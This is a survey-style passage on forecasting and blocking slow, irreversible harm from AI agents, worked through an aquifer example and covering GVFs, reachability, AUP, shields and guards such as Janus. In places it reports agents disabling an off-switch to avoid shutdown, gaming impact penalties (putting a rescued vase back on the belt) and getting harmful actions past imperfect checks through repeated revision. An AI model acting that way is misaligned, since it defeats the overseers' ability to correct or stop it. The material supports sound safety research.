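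The study also compared GVFs with the more familiar method of forecasting the sensor reading exactly 100 steps ahead. On five sensors, the GVF forecasts had lower errors relative to how much their targets varied. This does not show that GVFs forecast better, because the two methods have different targets, and a discounted sum is smoother than a single reading. A clearer advantage of GVFs is that TD learning can correct them after every step, while the other method's forecasts can't be checked until 100 steps later.

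All these horizons are much shorter than the time the harms take to develop. The plant's longest horizon was about 17 minutes. A change in chemical dosing can take half an hour to affect the pressure on the filter, and Janjua and colleagues say that overdosing can reduce the filter's efficiency over the long run. The aquifer's 60 days is about 5,000 times the plant's longest horizon and about 650,000 times the robot's. A forecaster can predict further ahead by taking one step per day, but then it gets very little data. The robot learned from 18,000 steps in 30 minutes, and collecting 18,000 daily readings would take 49 years.

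Records from many similar systems can make up for this. *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction* (Yan, Sarabi and colleagues, 2026) forecasts how long simulated jet engines will run before failing, which is the closest of these experiments to predicting when a resource will run out. The cumulant was 1 for each cycle of operation until failure, and γ was 0.995, a horizon of about 200 cycles. A discounted count of the time left can be converted back into an ordinary count. For the full aquifer at γ = 0.99, the discounted number of days left is 45.3, which converts to ln(1 − 0.01 × 45.3) / ln 0.99 ≈ 60 days.

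In the most relevant test, Yan and colleagues cut the engine records into short, anonymous pieces and trained on a tenth of them. TD learning could use every piece, since each one shows how an engine changes from one cycle to the next. An otherwise identical network trained just on known failure dates could use only the pieces that ended in failure. Across four sets of engines, the average error was 23–26% of an engine's life with TD learning and 41–65% without it. With complete records the gap was much smaller: 20–22% with TD learning and 22–29% without it.

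For the aquifer, this suggests that a few years of data from each of many wells could be useful even if most of the wells never turned salty. But an error of 25% on a 60-day countdown is 15 days, and the true errors may be larger, because Yan and colleagues chose some settings by their performance on the test engines. Their forecasts also don't include actions. They predict when an engine will fail if its operators keep using it as they did in the records, so they can't be used to compare that with gentler use.

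### How the reference policy changes the forecast

Comparing actions requires an assumption about what the agent will do afterwards, and this can matter more than the accuracy of the forecast. Suppose the agent is choosing today's pumping rate with 1,000 units in the aquifer, and a perfect forecaster predicts the salt damage at γ = 0.99:

| Assumed pumping from tomorrow | Damage if high today | Damage if low today | Difference |
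|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 54.7 | 54.2 | 0.55 |
| Same as today | 54.7 | 0 | 54.7 |

If the forecast assumes low pumping from tomorrow onward, a day of high pumping looks harmless until the stock is down to 410 units, as described earlier. One more day of high pumping then raises the predicted damage from 0 to 99. Each of these forecasts is correct, but anyone relying on them gets no warning until the last day.

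If the forecast assumes high pumping forever, the predicted damage is large from the start, but today's choice hardly affects it. Pumping low today only delays the salt from day 60 to day 61, which reduces the discounted damage by 0.55. The extra income from high pumping is 1, so subtracting predicted damage from income would not change the agent's choice. This remains true later, because a one-day delay always reduces the discounted damage by 1%, or only 0.99 even at 410 units. The agent would ruin the aquifer despite a correct forecast, because each day's forecast assumes high pumping on later days, which would cause the damage whatever the agent did that day.

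Graves, Rezaee and Scheideman (2020), in *Perception as prediction using general value functions in autonomous driving applications*, chose the assumption in the last row of the table. They forecast what will happen if a car keeps doing what it is doing. The cumulant is 1 when the space in front of the car is clear and 0 when it is not. They argue that drivers seldom change the throttle, brakes or steering abruptly, so the policies worth considering are mostly smooth. Pumping rates may be similar, since people tend to leave them alone once set. With this assumption, the forecast clearly separates high pumping from low, but it also attributes to a single day of high pumping the damage that 60 such days would cause. An agent that weighed this damage against one day's extra income would not pump at the high rate unless the aquifer had more than 458 days of spare water.

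Forecasting the fall in the stock avoids much of this trouble. If the agent pumps low from tomorrow, the stock falls over the next 30 days by 10 units if it pumps high today and by 0 if it pumps low today. If it pumps high from tomorrow, the stock falls by 300 and 290 units respectively. The difference is 10 units in both cases because a day's pumping removes its water at once. The forecast must end before the spare water runs out, because under constant high pumping the stock eventually falls by the full 600 units whichever rate the agent chooses today.

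The fall in the stock is also easier to learn, because the learner gets a new measurement of the water level every day and does not have to wait for the first salt. But the designer has to supply what the forecaster did not learn, namely where the danger lies and how much each unit of water matters. Spreading the damage of 100 evenly over the 600 spare units would give a penalty of 1.67 for every 10 units pumped. That is more than the extra income of 1, so even a fully myopic agent would pump low. But this penalty is the same for the first spare unit as for the last, so the agent would leave all the spare water in the ground.

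The reference policy also limits how much foresight the selector gains. Sutton and colleagues restate the standard result that an agent always picking the action with the best Q-value under some fixed policy does at least as well as that policy. A selector that uses such a forecast gets one round of long-horizon improvement, and no more if the reference policy never changes. But if the reference policy is "as now" and the operator keeps retraining the forecaster on the selector's current behavior, each retraining changes the reference policy. The selector can then keep improving, as with the recommender system described earlier. A designer who wants to limit the agent's foresight should therefore write the reference policy down and keep it constant.

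### Forecasts that score well but give no warning

A GVF can have a low error and still be useless as a warning. Kearney, Koop and Pilarski (2020), in *What's a good prediction?*, illustrate this with a signal that jumps from 0 to 1, stays there for a while and drops back. They compare two forecasts of its discounted sum at γ = 0.3. One rises before each jump and falls before each drop, as a forecast should. The other repeats the signal's previous value, which they call tracking. It always changes late, yet it has the lower total error. They note that a collision forecast is no use if it comes after the collision.

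The problem also occurs in real data. *When is a Prediction Knowledge?* (Kearney and Pilarski, 2019) compares forecasts of the elbow angle of a robotic arm operated by a person, looking about 2.5 seconds ahead. The forecast that only tracked the angle had a lower error than the one that anticipated it, both from moment to moment and over the whole trial.

Kearney and colleagues then tested what happens when other forecasts depend on a tracking forecast. An agent in a walled pen in Minecraft learned to forecast whether it would touch a wall if it reached out. One version of the forecaster used the pixels on the screen. The other had a single constant input, so it could not tell one place from another and predicted a wall only when the agent was already touching one. The researchers scored both with an estimate of the same quantity that White and colleagues had used to avoid test runs, and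 the constant-input version scored better. Further forecasts built on that version, about whether there was a wall to the left or right, were badly wrong. As the agent turned away from a wall, one of them predicted a wall on its left. Yet the error scores of these further forecasts were only slightly worse than those of forecasts built on the pixel version. This is a serious problem for harm monitors, because designers most need a measure that avoids test runs when a test run would cause the harm.

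As a remedy, Kearney and colleagues propose checking whether the forecaster relies on relevant inputs. They give each input its own learning rate, which shrinks as that input's weight settles, and divide the size of the weight by the learning rate. A high result means the input has a large and stable influence on the forecast. This measure separated the good touch forecast from the tracking one, which the learning rates alone did not. But the evidence comes from one simple room, where the researchers could see the right answer for themselves. A forecaster might also rely on relevant inputs and still warn too late, so it would be sensible to check how long before past events the forecast began to rise.

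Tracking does less harm when the forecast quantity changes steadily. If the stock fell by 10 units yesterday and pumping stays the same, repeating yesterday's figure gives the right answer for tomorrow. A tracking forecast of the water level would be wrong when the trend changed, for example at the start of a drought, but new measurements would correct it within days. A tracking forecast of salt would not be corrected until the salt arrived.

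Sherstan, White and colleagues (2016), in *Introspective Agents*, suggest giving each forecast its own measures of confidence, also learned as GVFs. These include how often the agent has visited similar states, the expected size of the TD error, and the variance. In their example, a robot in a three-by-three grid forecasts the colours of the walls. It visits the upper-left corner often, so it has reason to trust its forecast for the left wall there, but the upper wall keeps changing colour, so the error for that wall stays high. They suggest that in a dangerous environment, low confidence could be a reason to proceed carefully or not at all. The paper is a proposal with a small example and does not test whether this prevents harm.

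The count of visits would be the most useful of these measures for rare damage. Before the first salt appears in the training data, a salt forecaster's TD errors are all 0, and so is the variance. Both measures would therefore indicate complete confidence in a forecaster that has learned nothing about salt. Only the count of visits would reveal the gap, by showing that the data contain no days on which the stock was near 400 units.

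## Predicting irreversible change and lost options

General value functions forecast only what a designer thought to measure. Someone who monitors the water level and the salt could still miss a nearby wetland drying out. Irreversibility is a useful indicator when nobody can list every harm, because it shows that an option is gone even if nobody knows who would have wanted it. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of a factory robot with a faulty reward function. If the robot goes to the wrong place, its designers can correct the function and lose little, but if it breaks an expensive machine, the correction comes too late and every later job that needed the machine suffers.

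### The value of keeping an option open

Economists worked out in the 1970s what such an option is worth. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers land that an owner can preserve or permanently develop, when the future benefits are uncertain. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the argument with two periods.

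Suppose that in the second period developed land will be worth 60, while preserved land will be worth either 100 or 0, with equal chances. An owner who compares averages today sees 60 against 50 and plans to develop. An owner who waits will learn which case holds, and will then preserve the land if it is worth 100 and develop it otherwise. That is worth 80 on average. The option value is the difference of 20:

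option value = E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

Here D and P are the second-period benefits of development and preservation. The option value is never negative, and it doesn't depend on the owner disliking risk. In this example, developing at once makes sense only if it brings an extra gain of more than 20 in the first period.

The option has value only because its owner expects to learn more and will still be free to act on it. An AI agent's designers, for example, might discover that they left something out of its reward. Preservation can also close off options. The OECD points out that money spent on specialised equipment, such as a fishing fleet, may be impossible to recover. A town that builds a desalination plant to spare its aquifer may also be unable to recover what it spent.

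### Estimating the chance of getting back

The simplest measures estimate how likely the agent is to return to an earlier state. Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, keep a running estimate Φ(s, a) for each action a in each state s:

1. When the agent takes action a in state s at step t, the program stores the pair with a deadline, t + K.
2. If the agent gets back to s by the deadline, the program records y = 1. If the deadline passes first, it records y = 0.
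3. It then updates the estimate: Φ(s, a) ← (1 − α)Φ(s, a) + αy, where α is a small learning rate.

With enough experience, Φ approaches the probability of returning within K steps. The program subtracts λ(1 − Φ) from the reward, so actions that are hard to reverse score lower. It also has an undo function that puts the agent back in the previous state when an action turns out much worse than expected.

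Sorstkins and colleagues tested the system on two small simulated tasks. In CliffWalking, where the agent has to walk along a cliff edge, the system reduced falls from 2.21 per episode to 0.004. In Taxi, it reduced illegal pick-ups and drop-offs from 110 per episode to 0.07. The improvement came from the undo function, which has no equivalent for harms such as a salty aquifer. With the undo function alone, the agent did about as well as with the full system. With the reversibility penalty alone, falls rose to 2.38 and illegal actions to 112, both slightly worse than with no safety measure. In Taxi, the full system used the undo function about 112 times per episode, which suggests that the agent kept attempting illegal moves and the program kept reversing them.

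The best deadline was K = 2 in CliffWalking and K = 0 in Taxi, but detecting slow damage requires a much longer one. Suppose the manager of the aquifer can also switch the pumps off, so that rain adds 5 units a day. Two days off then restore what one day of high pumping removes. An estimator with K = 2 that learned from such pauses would rate every day of high pumping except the last as reversible, even though the stock was falling by 10 units a day. If the salt took two weeks to arrive, the estimator would rate even the last day as reversible, because the water level would recover before the salt arrived.

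Comparing the aquifer's current level with its level on a fixed earlier date would reveal the gradual loss. After 15 days of high pumping, the aquifer needs 30 days to refill, so a test of whether it could return to its original level within 30 days would fail from day 16 on.

Φ also depends on what the agent does. If it never rests the pumps, the aquifer never refills, and Φ falls to 0 for an action that someone else could easily reverse. *POLAR* (2026) lists several other learned measures, including one based on precedence, which is how often one state comes after another in the agent's experience. A figure near 1 suggests a one-way change, and a figure near 0.5 suggests that the agent moves freely between the two states. Under constant high pumping, 900 units always comes after 1,000, so this measure would classify the fall as irreversible. The aquifer could still refill if the pumps were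 rested, although it will not recover under the present manager.

### Learning from people which states are irreversible

Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, instead train a classifier on a person's labels of whether states are reversible. Their simulated robots sometimes end up in states that they can't escape alone, for example after pushing an object off a table. The person doesn't have to label every step, because every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so each record has at most one turning point. The program finds it by requesting a label for the middle of the record, then for the middle of the half that must contain the turning point, and so on. A record of 25,000 steps needs about 15 labels.

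The robot learns to avoid states that the classifier marks as irreversible, and requests help when the estimated probability that its current state is reversible falls below 0.5. In a maze task, the method needed 3,260 labels, compared with 200,000 for methods that require a label at every step. In two object-handling tasks, the robots needed 80 and 124 resets, or about one every 25,000 steps.

After asking for help, the robot could take some random actions before the person reset it, which gave the classifier more examples of irreversible states. Xie and colleagues warn that if such states first appear late in training, the classifier may mislabel them as reversible, which would delay the robot's call for help. A classifier for the aquifer, like the salt forecasts, would need examples from a simulator or from other aquifers.

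A detector trained on examples from one setting may not work well in another. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) tested whether vision-language models, which take both images and text, can recognise irreversible states in simulated robot scenes. Asking a model directly produced almost no correct detections. A simple classifier fitted to the model's internal features was highly accurate, so those features did contain the relevant information, but such classifiers failed in scenes with a different structure.

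Designers of software agents can often classify actions in advance. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes actions that change nothing, actions with an exact inverse, actions that someone can only compensate for with extra effort or money, and actions that no one can reverse or compensate for. Better tools can make an action easier to reverse, but a better model cannot. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) adds that an undo command is not enough to justify letting an agent act alone. The agent also needs a copy of the earlier state, permission to restore it, and a tested way to do so, and the restoration must not destroy later work. Restoring last week's database, for example, would erase this week's orders.

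### Counting the states that remain within reach

A test of whether the agent can return to one particular state doesn't measure how much the agent has lost. Once an agent has broken one vase, it can never get back to the starting state, so breaking a hundred more doesn't change the result. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, solve this by looking at every state the agent could have reached.

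They first define the reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x. If the quickest route takes N steps, R is γ_r^N, where γ_r is a discount factor for travel time. (When outcomes are random, R is the highest expected value of γ_r^N that any policy achieves.) At γ_r = 1, R is simply the probability of ever getting there. The relative reachability measure is the average loss of reachability over all states:

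d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_y max( R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0 )

Here, s is the actual state, s′ is a comparison state, and |S| is the number of states. The max means that only losses count, so states that have become easier to reach do not offset them.

Take 60 water levels from 1,000 to 410 units, in steps of 10, and one further state for the salty aquifer. With the full aquifer as the comparison state, the measure gives:

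| After | No discounting (γ_r = 1) | Discounting (γ_r = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day of high pumping | 0 | 0.0003 |
| 59 days of high pumping | 0 | 0.24 |
| Salt enters | 0.98 | 0.74 |

Without discounting, the monitor gives no warning until the salt arrives, because rain could still refill the aquifer until then. With discounting, the higher water levels count as partly lost before that point, because recovery takes longer as pumping continues. After 59 days of high pumping, refilling the aquifer would take 118 days with the pumps off.

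The measure takes a lot of computation because it needs the reachability of every state from every state, which is 3,721 pairs for these 61 states and 10^18 for a world with a billion. Krakovna and colleagues say the exact measure is not tractable beyond gridworlds, which are simple simulated worlds made of squares. They suggest using a set of representative states, as the table above does for the aquifer, but someone then has to choose them.

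### Measuring the ability to pursue other goals

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, replaces reachable states with achievable goals. Turner and colleagues give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions that have nothing to do with its task. For each of them, the agent learns the Q-values of the best policy for collecting that reward. The penalty for an action is the total change in these Q-values compared with doing nothing (written ∅):

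Penalty(s, a) = Σ_i | Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅) |

Dividing by the sum of the Q-values for doing nothing makes the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards. The agent then maximises

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅)

Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, with Q-values of 10, 8 and 6 if the agent does nothing and 10, 2 and 9 if it pushes a crate into a corner. The changes are 0, 6 and 3, so the scaled penalty is 9/24, or 0.375. At λ = 0.67, pushing the crate reduces the agent's reward by about 0.25. The gain on the third goal counts as much as a loss would, partly because an agent penalized only for losses could avoid shutdown without penalty.

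Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, by default with 30 auxiliary reward functions that each assigned a random number between 0 and 1 to every state. Even with random functions, the agent generally completed its task without pushing a crate into a corner or bumping into a person, and five functions were enough. Random functions probably work because the same kinds of damage interfere with many different goals. A version of AUP with a perfect model of the world achieved the best outcome in all five gridworlds, compared with three for relative reachability and two for ordinary Q-learning. Turner and colleagues attribute the difference between AUP and relative reachability to the choice of comparison state and to AUP counting gains as well as losses. They expect that relative reachability would also pass all five with those changes.

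A version of AUP without a world model failed one of the tests, in which the agent would be switched off unless it disabled the off-switch within two steps. For an auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, disabling the switch at once is worth 250 at the default γ of 0.996. Doing nothing is worth 249, because the Q-value assumes that the agent will disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is therefore 1 when it should be close to 250. The aquifer forecasts have the same problem if they assume the best behaviour from tomorrow on. The version of AUP with a world model avoided this problem by simulating nine steps of doing nothing before comparing Q-values.

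A year later, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns reward for building or removing certain patterns, and side effects are disturbances to green cells that the reward ignores. The researchers used a single auxiliary reward, produced by a small network that had learned to compress the screen into one number. They compared AUP with the same training algorithm, PPO, without a penalty:

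| Task | Side effects as a share of PPO's | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 27.8% | Higher than PPO's |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower than PPO's |
| Build patterns while other cells appear at random | 39% | 111% of PPO's |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same as PPO's |

In two of these tasks, a cruder penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state reduced side effects more than AUP did, but the agent also earned less reward. In the task where cells appeared at random, the agent usually earned no reward under the cruder penalty, so AUP's advantage was clearest when the world was changing by itself. AUP's penalty also had to be the right size, because the agent stopped moving when λ was too high. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) later adapted AUP's penalty to language-model agents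 by replacing the Q-values with scores from separate overseers.

The penalty applies on the same step as the action, so even a fully myopic selector would respond to it. But the gridworld episodes lasted at most 20 steps, so they provide little evidence about slow damage. AUP's Q-values also cover about 250 future steps at γ = 0.996, so, like the control demons in Horde, they amount to long-range plans that an agent could follow. Turner (2022) acknowledges that the thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* offers no reliable way to prevent power-seeking.

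### Choosing what to compare with

Both relative reachability and AUP depend on a comparison state, and choosing that state poorly can make the agent behave worse than it would with no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues show this with a conveyor belt example.

Suppose a conveyor belt is carrying sushi to a hungry customer, and the agent only has to walk to a goal square. If the agent's penalty compares the current state with the starting state, the agent takes the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would be an irreversible change. With this comparison, relative reachability and AUP both scored 0 on a scale where 1 is ideal, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. An agent managing an aquifer with the same kind of penalty might try to stop farmers from planting new crops.

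Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had never acted solves this problem, since the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But suppose the belt is carrying a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. An intact vase then counts as a deviation on every later step, because it would have broken without the agent. So the agent rescues the vase, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt. Relative reachability with discounting scored 0 here, against 0.98 for an agent with no penalty.

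The third choice is to compare each action with doing nothing on that step alone. The agent is penalized only once for rescuing the vase, when it collects the reward, and has no reason to put it back. This comparison worked well in both conveyor-belt tests. To catch delayed effects, the program also has to simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing after the current step. Otherwise an agent could put a vase on the belt without penalty, because by the time the vase broke, the comparison state would contain a broken vase too.

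But this choice can also remove the incentive to prevent damage. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes an agent that opens the front door on its way to the shops. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent receives the penalty for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, and closing the door does not reduce that penalty. Lindner and colleagues conclude that designers need a new comparison that discourages agents from undoing the purpose of their task but lets them prevent damage from their own earlier actions.

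Doing nothing isn't always safe or even well defined. If a driver does nothing on a winding road, the car will crash, so an agent driving it would receive no penalty for spilling coffee that the crash would have spilt anyway. For the aquifer, "doing nothing" could mean switching the pumps off or leaving them as they are. If the pumps are already running high and the designer chooses the second meaning, continued high pumping is the baseline and never incurs a penalty, so the monitor would miss the gradual loss it was meant to detect.

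### Good irreversible acts and other people's options

Some irreversible acts are worth it. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of breaking eggs to make an omelette. Penalizing irreversible acts, rather than banning them, lets an agent make the omelette if the reward is large enough. But the measures cannot distinguish good irreversible changes from bad ones. Lindner and colleagues expect this limitation to leave designers with an agent that either does nothing or causes harm in worlds where small actions have large and unpredictable effects, as with the weather.

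The measures also track the agent's own options, not other people's. If the agent's wells were deeper than those of neighbouring farms, a falling water table could dry up the farms' wells long before it limited what the agent could do. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) propose rewarding the agent for the future returns that others in its environment can expect.

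Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value, and learning those weights from human feedback. Both would make the measures more relevant, but they require information about what people will want from the aquifer. A monitor that depends more on that information is less able to protect options that nobody has thought of yet.

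## Using a harm forecast to block an action or warn someone

A harm forecast prevents harm only if it affects what the agent or its operators do. The simplest way to use a forecast is through a fixed rule, such as switching to low pumping whenever predicted salt damage passes a certain level. The designer chooses the response in advance, so the agent can respond to predicted long-term harm without its short-horizon selector having to plan further ahead.

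### A fixed response to a forecast

Pilarski, Butcher and colleagues (2022), in *The Frost Hollow Experiments*, call this arrangement Pavlovian control, after Ivan Pavlov's experiments with dogs. A dog salivates when food enters its mouth. If a bell regularly precedes the food, the dog comes to salivate at the bell, so its mouth is ready sooner. Learning changes when the response happens but not what the response is. In the machine version, a program learns the forecast, while the designer fixes two responses, a₁ and a₂, and the threshold τ:

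if the forecast is above τ, do a₁; otherwise do a₂

For a countdown, the rule is reversed, and the response follows when the predicted time left drops to τ or below.

The best threshold depends on the forecast's horizon, its accuracy and the lead time needed to respond. Suppose the agent must start cutting its pumping 30 days before the salt would arrive, because the town needs four weeks to arrange another water supply. With a perfect forecast at γ = 0.99, the threshold should be 100 × 0.99^30, or about 74. At γ = 0.8 it would be 0.12, and ordinary estimation errors could easily hide a value that small.

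The threshold needs a margin because the forecast is noisy. If the forecast can be 5% too low, a threshold of 74 could trigger the response about five days late. Lowering the threshold to 70.3 prevents this, but when the forecast is 5% too high, the response starts 40 days before the salt, ten days earlier than necessary. At 1 per day, those ten days cost 10 in income.

When the forecast is a probability, the manager can weigh the cost of false alarms directly. A response that costs C and prevents a harm of size H is worthwhile if the probability of harm is above C/H. If cutting the pumping costs 20 and the salt would cost 100, the threshold is 20%. This rule assumes that the probability is accurate and that the manager gains nothing by waiting for more information.

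When a harm is rare, even a monitor that is usually right will raise many false alarms. Suppose a monitor checks the aquifer every day and raises a false alarm on 1% of safe days. If salt threatens the aquifer once in 20 years, the monitor will raise about 73 false alarms for each real threat. Requiring the forecast to stay high for several days would prevent some of these false alarms but shorten the lead time.

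*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sets its thresholds using only runs known to be safe. The general method is to collect risk scores from such runs and set the threshold at a high percentile. At the 99th percentile, about 1% of scores from similar safe runs would cross it. This suits rare damage because it needs no examples of harm, but it controls only false alarms, so a forecaster that had learned nothing about salt could pass this calibration and still miss the salt.

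### How successful warnings can spoil the forecast

A response that prevents harm also removes the evidence the forecaster learns from. Parker, Dawson and Pilarski (2023) studied this in *Continually Learned Pavlovian Signalling Without Forgetting for Human-in-the-Loop Robotic Control*, using a robot arm that swung from side to side in a box. A program predicted contact with the walls, and when its forecast rose above a threshold, the arm backed off and changed direction. Each swing without contact then lowered the forecast a little, until it dropped below the threshold and the arm hit the wall again.

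In automated trials of 50 back-and-forth motions, off-policy learning led to more contacts than one of the two ordinary TD methods, even though it can estimate what would happen if the arm kept going. Parker and colleagues got better results from a simpler change, basing the warning on the forecast for a position slightly ahead of the arm. The arm usually turned back before reaching that position, so the program did not overwrite what it had learned there. When a person steered the arm, the forecast had to be for a position further ahead, to allow for reaction time and a delay in the warning sound, and the person still hit the wall once in one trial.

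An aquifer forecaster could go wrong in the same way if it were repeatedly trained on cases where the stock fell to 700 units, pumping dropped and no salt followed. Freezing the forecaster would prevent this, but the water treatment plant's frozen forecasts failed when conditions changed. A designer could instead keep training the forecaster and include old records of salt in every round.

### Removing actions from the agent's menu

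A veto lets the selector choose, but only among actions whose predicted harm is acceptable:

allowed actions = { a : H(s, a) ≤ τ }

H(s, a) is the harm estimate for action a in state s. The selector picks the action with the highest short-term value among those the filter allows. Researchers call this kind of filter a shield, especially when it relies on explicit rules or a model of the environment. If H is a learned value function, they call H a safety critic.

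The designer must also decide what the agent does if the veto blocks every action. In a severe drought, for example, even low pumping might bring in the salt. The agent then needs a fallback, such as taking the action with the lowest predicted harm, switching the pumps off, or handing the decision to a person. The veto must exempt the fallback and any command to shut the agent down, or the system could get stuck. Every fallback has risks, since switching off the pumps leaves the town without water and a person may take days to answer.

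A monitor should block an action while a safe alternative still exists. For example, if salt reaches the wells two weeks after the pumping that let it in, a veto based on a one-week forecast will first block high pumping when the salt is already on its way and low pumping can no longer prevent the damage. The forecast must therefore cover more than the time between the last chance to prevent the harm and the harm itself.

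Vetoes for language-model agents often send a blocked action back for revision and then check the new version. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this type of veto in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. Revision lets the agent continue after a block, but it gives a harmful action more chances to pass an imperfect check. If the check missed 5% of harmful actions at random, an agent that proposed ten harmful versions would get at least one through about 40% of the time. Limiting the number of attempts and then using the fallback would reduce this risk.

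### Janus: forecasting the rest of a run before judging it

Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Janus*, trained a veto for agents that use software tools. In one of their examples, an agent has set up a graphics program that depends on a particular driver. Later, it plans to install a newer driver for a different job, which would break the earlier setup. The installation looks harmless unless the guard connects it with the earlier work. At each step, the guard does the following:

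1. It reads the user's instruction and the record of the run so far.
2. It writes a short summary of what the agent will probably do next and what will result, without judging it.
3. It reads the summary together with the record and labels the run safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. Only the last label blocks the action.

One 8-billion-parameter model makes both the forecasts and the judgements. Xiong and colleagues trained it on 75,180 examples from simulated runs that used no real tools. Half of the reward for a forecast depended on how well it matched the actual continuation, and half on the quality of the resulting judgements.

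They tested the guard on 570 tasks from LPS-Bench, which covers risks that emerge from delayed consequences in computer use. They also measured how many ordinary tasks the agent completed on another benchmark, AgentDojo:

| Guard | Unsafe rate, LPS-Bench | Ordinary tasks completed, AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.842 | 0.680 |
| Janus | 0.075 | 0.680 |
| Janus without training on anticipation | 0.211 | 0.526 |
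| Janus with that training, but no forecast when judging | 0.163 | 0.557 |
| Janus given the true continuation | 0.053 | 0.680 |

The forecasts made the guard better at stopping unsafe runs and less likely to obstruct ordinary work. When the guard was given the true continuation instead of a forecast, the unsafe rate was still 0.053, so most of the remaining failures did not come from poor forecasts. Xiong and colleagues trained and evaluated each version only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The training reward also affected the balance between safety and usefulness. When three-quarters of the forecast's reward came from the judgements, the average unsafe rate over three benchmarks fell from 0.072 to 0.034, but the agent completed only 46% of the ordinary tasks.

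The guard was much weaker early in a run. The unsafe rate on LPS-Bench was 0.498 when the guard had only the first quarter of each run and 0.279 when it had half. Its forecasts stop at the end of the run, so they do not cover effects that develop over the following months. If a pump controller started a new run every morning, the guard could predict that day's fall of 10 units but would have no forecast for day 60.

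Forecasters without this special training have a mixed record. Zhao and colleagues used each of four general-purpose models as both agent and forecaster. In digital workflows, a veto raised all four models' safety scores by about 3 to 10 points out of 100, but three of them completed less of their work. In simulated household tasks, the share of runs confirmed as both safe and successful rose for one model and fell for the other three. Compared with having no forecast, the veto used about six times as many tokens in the digital workflows and about three times as many in the household tasks.

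Some of the safety gains remained when Zhao and colleagues corrupted the forecasts, so part of the benefit may come from making the agent reconsider. They also found that predictions of safety problems were much worse over longer horizons. For slow damage, this is more worrying than the extra cost.

### Warning an agent or a person

An advisory signal leaves the decision to whoever receives it. Pilarski and colleagues tested such signals in a game called Frost Hollow. The player collects heat by standing in a sunbeam and earns a point when the heat gauge is full. A cold wind blows from time to time, and a player caught in the open loses all the collected heat. Shelter is three steps away, so the player has to leave before the wind starts.

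In the simplest version, one program learned to predict the wind and sent a single bit, on or off, to a second program that controlled the player. The bit's meaning was not built into the second program, which had to learn how to use it. With a countdown forecast, the bit switched on when the predicted time to the wind was three steps or less. The player earned no points without a predictor, but earned them consistently with almost every version of the predictor, even when the timing of the wind varied.

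The warnings did not always help. In an easier version, where the gauge could fill between two gusts and the player could simply stay in the sunbeam, a player with perfect warnings did worse than a player with none. Pilarski and colleagues suggest that the player had to learn to ignore the warnings, which takes longer than learning without them. An accurate forecast of harm can make decisions worse if the recipient has no use for it.

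In *Assessing Human Interaction in Virtual Reality With Continually Learning Prediction Agents*, Brenneis, Butcher and colleagues (2021) tried the game in virtual reality, using a vibrating hand controller for the warnings. The only participant, a member of the research team, played 90 five-minute rounds. The participant needed 0.89 seconds to get out of the wind, so a warning with less notice than that was useless.

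The study compared two predictors. The first divided time finely and was eventually more accurate, but when the wind was regular, it took six or seven gusts to give reliably useful warnings. The second divided time more coarsely and took only two gusts. The participant often left the sunbeam before the first predictor's warning but nearly always waited for the second's. Early usefulness may matter more for trust than eventual accuracy, although results from one expert player can't establish this.

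Trust also led the participant to take risks. The participant described "racing the pulse", or staying after the warning in the hope of filling the gauge before the wind came. Of the 14 times the participant scored a point between a warning and the wind, 13 were with the fast learner. That predictor also tended to warn earlier than necessary, which left more time to race. The participant also reported relying on the cues, and no longer counting the seconds, sooner than was wise.

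A manager dealing with slow damage would have far fewer chances to learn when to trust a warning. The manager might ignore a real warning after dozens of false alarms. Years of accurate forecasts might also lead the manager to stop checking the wells, or to keep pumping after a warning because previous ones had left time to spare.

Language-model agents can also neglect advice, or react to it without correcting the problem. When Zhao and colleagues offered agents optional forecasts, the agents consulted them at rates of 25% to 47% in digital workflows and 0% to 16% in household tasks. In the digital workflows, agents that consulted a forecast changed their action about 90% of the time, but safety improved at most 20% of the time.

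### Simulating how advice spreads through society

Advice can also concern effects far beyond one run. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to simulate what might happen if people followed another model's answer. The simulator lists events that the answer could cause, then events that those could cause, and so on. It rates each event's likelihood and severity as low, medium or high, and its timing as days, months or years. The search ends at a set depth or when all the new events are unlikely. The simulator then describes how the most important events would affect particular groups, such as small business owners, and the model that wrote the answer uses these descriptions to revise it.

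Sun and colleagues tested this on 100 prompts that look harmless but could lead to indirect harm. The simulation improved recognition of these prompts by over 20%. On three existing safety benchmarks, another model used as a judge rated the revised answers above those of the strongest alternative method more than 70% of the time on average.

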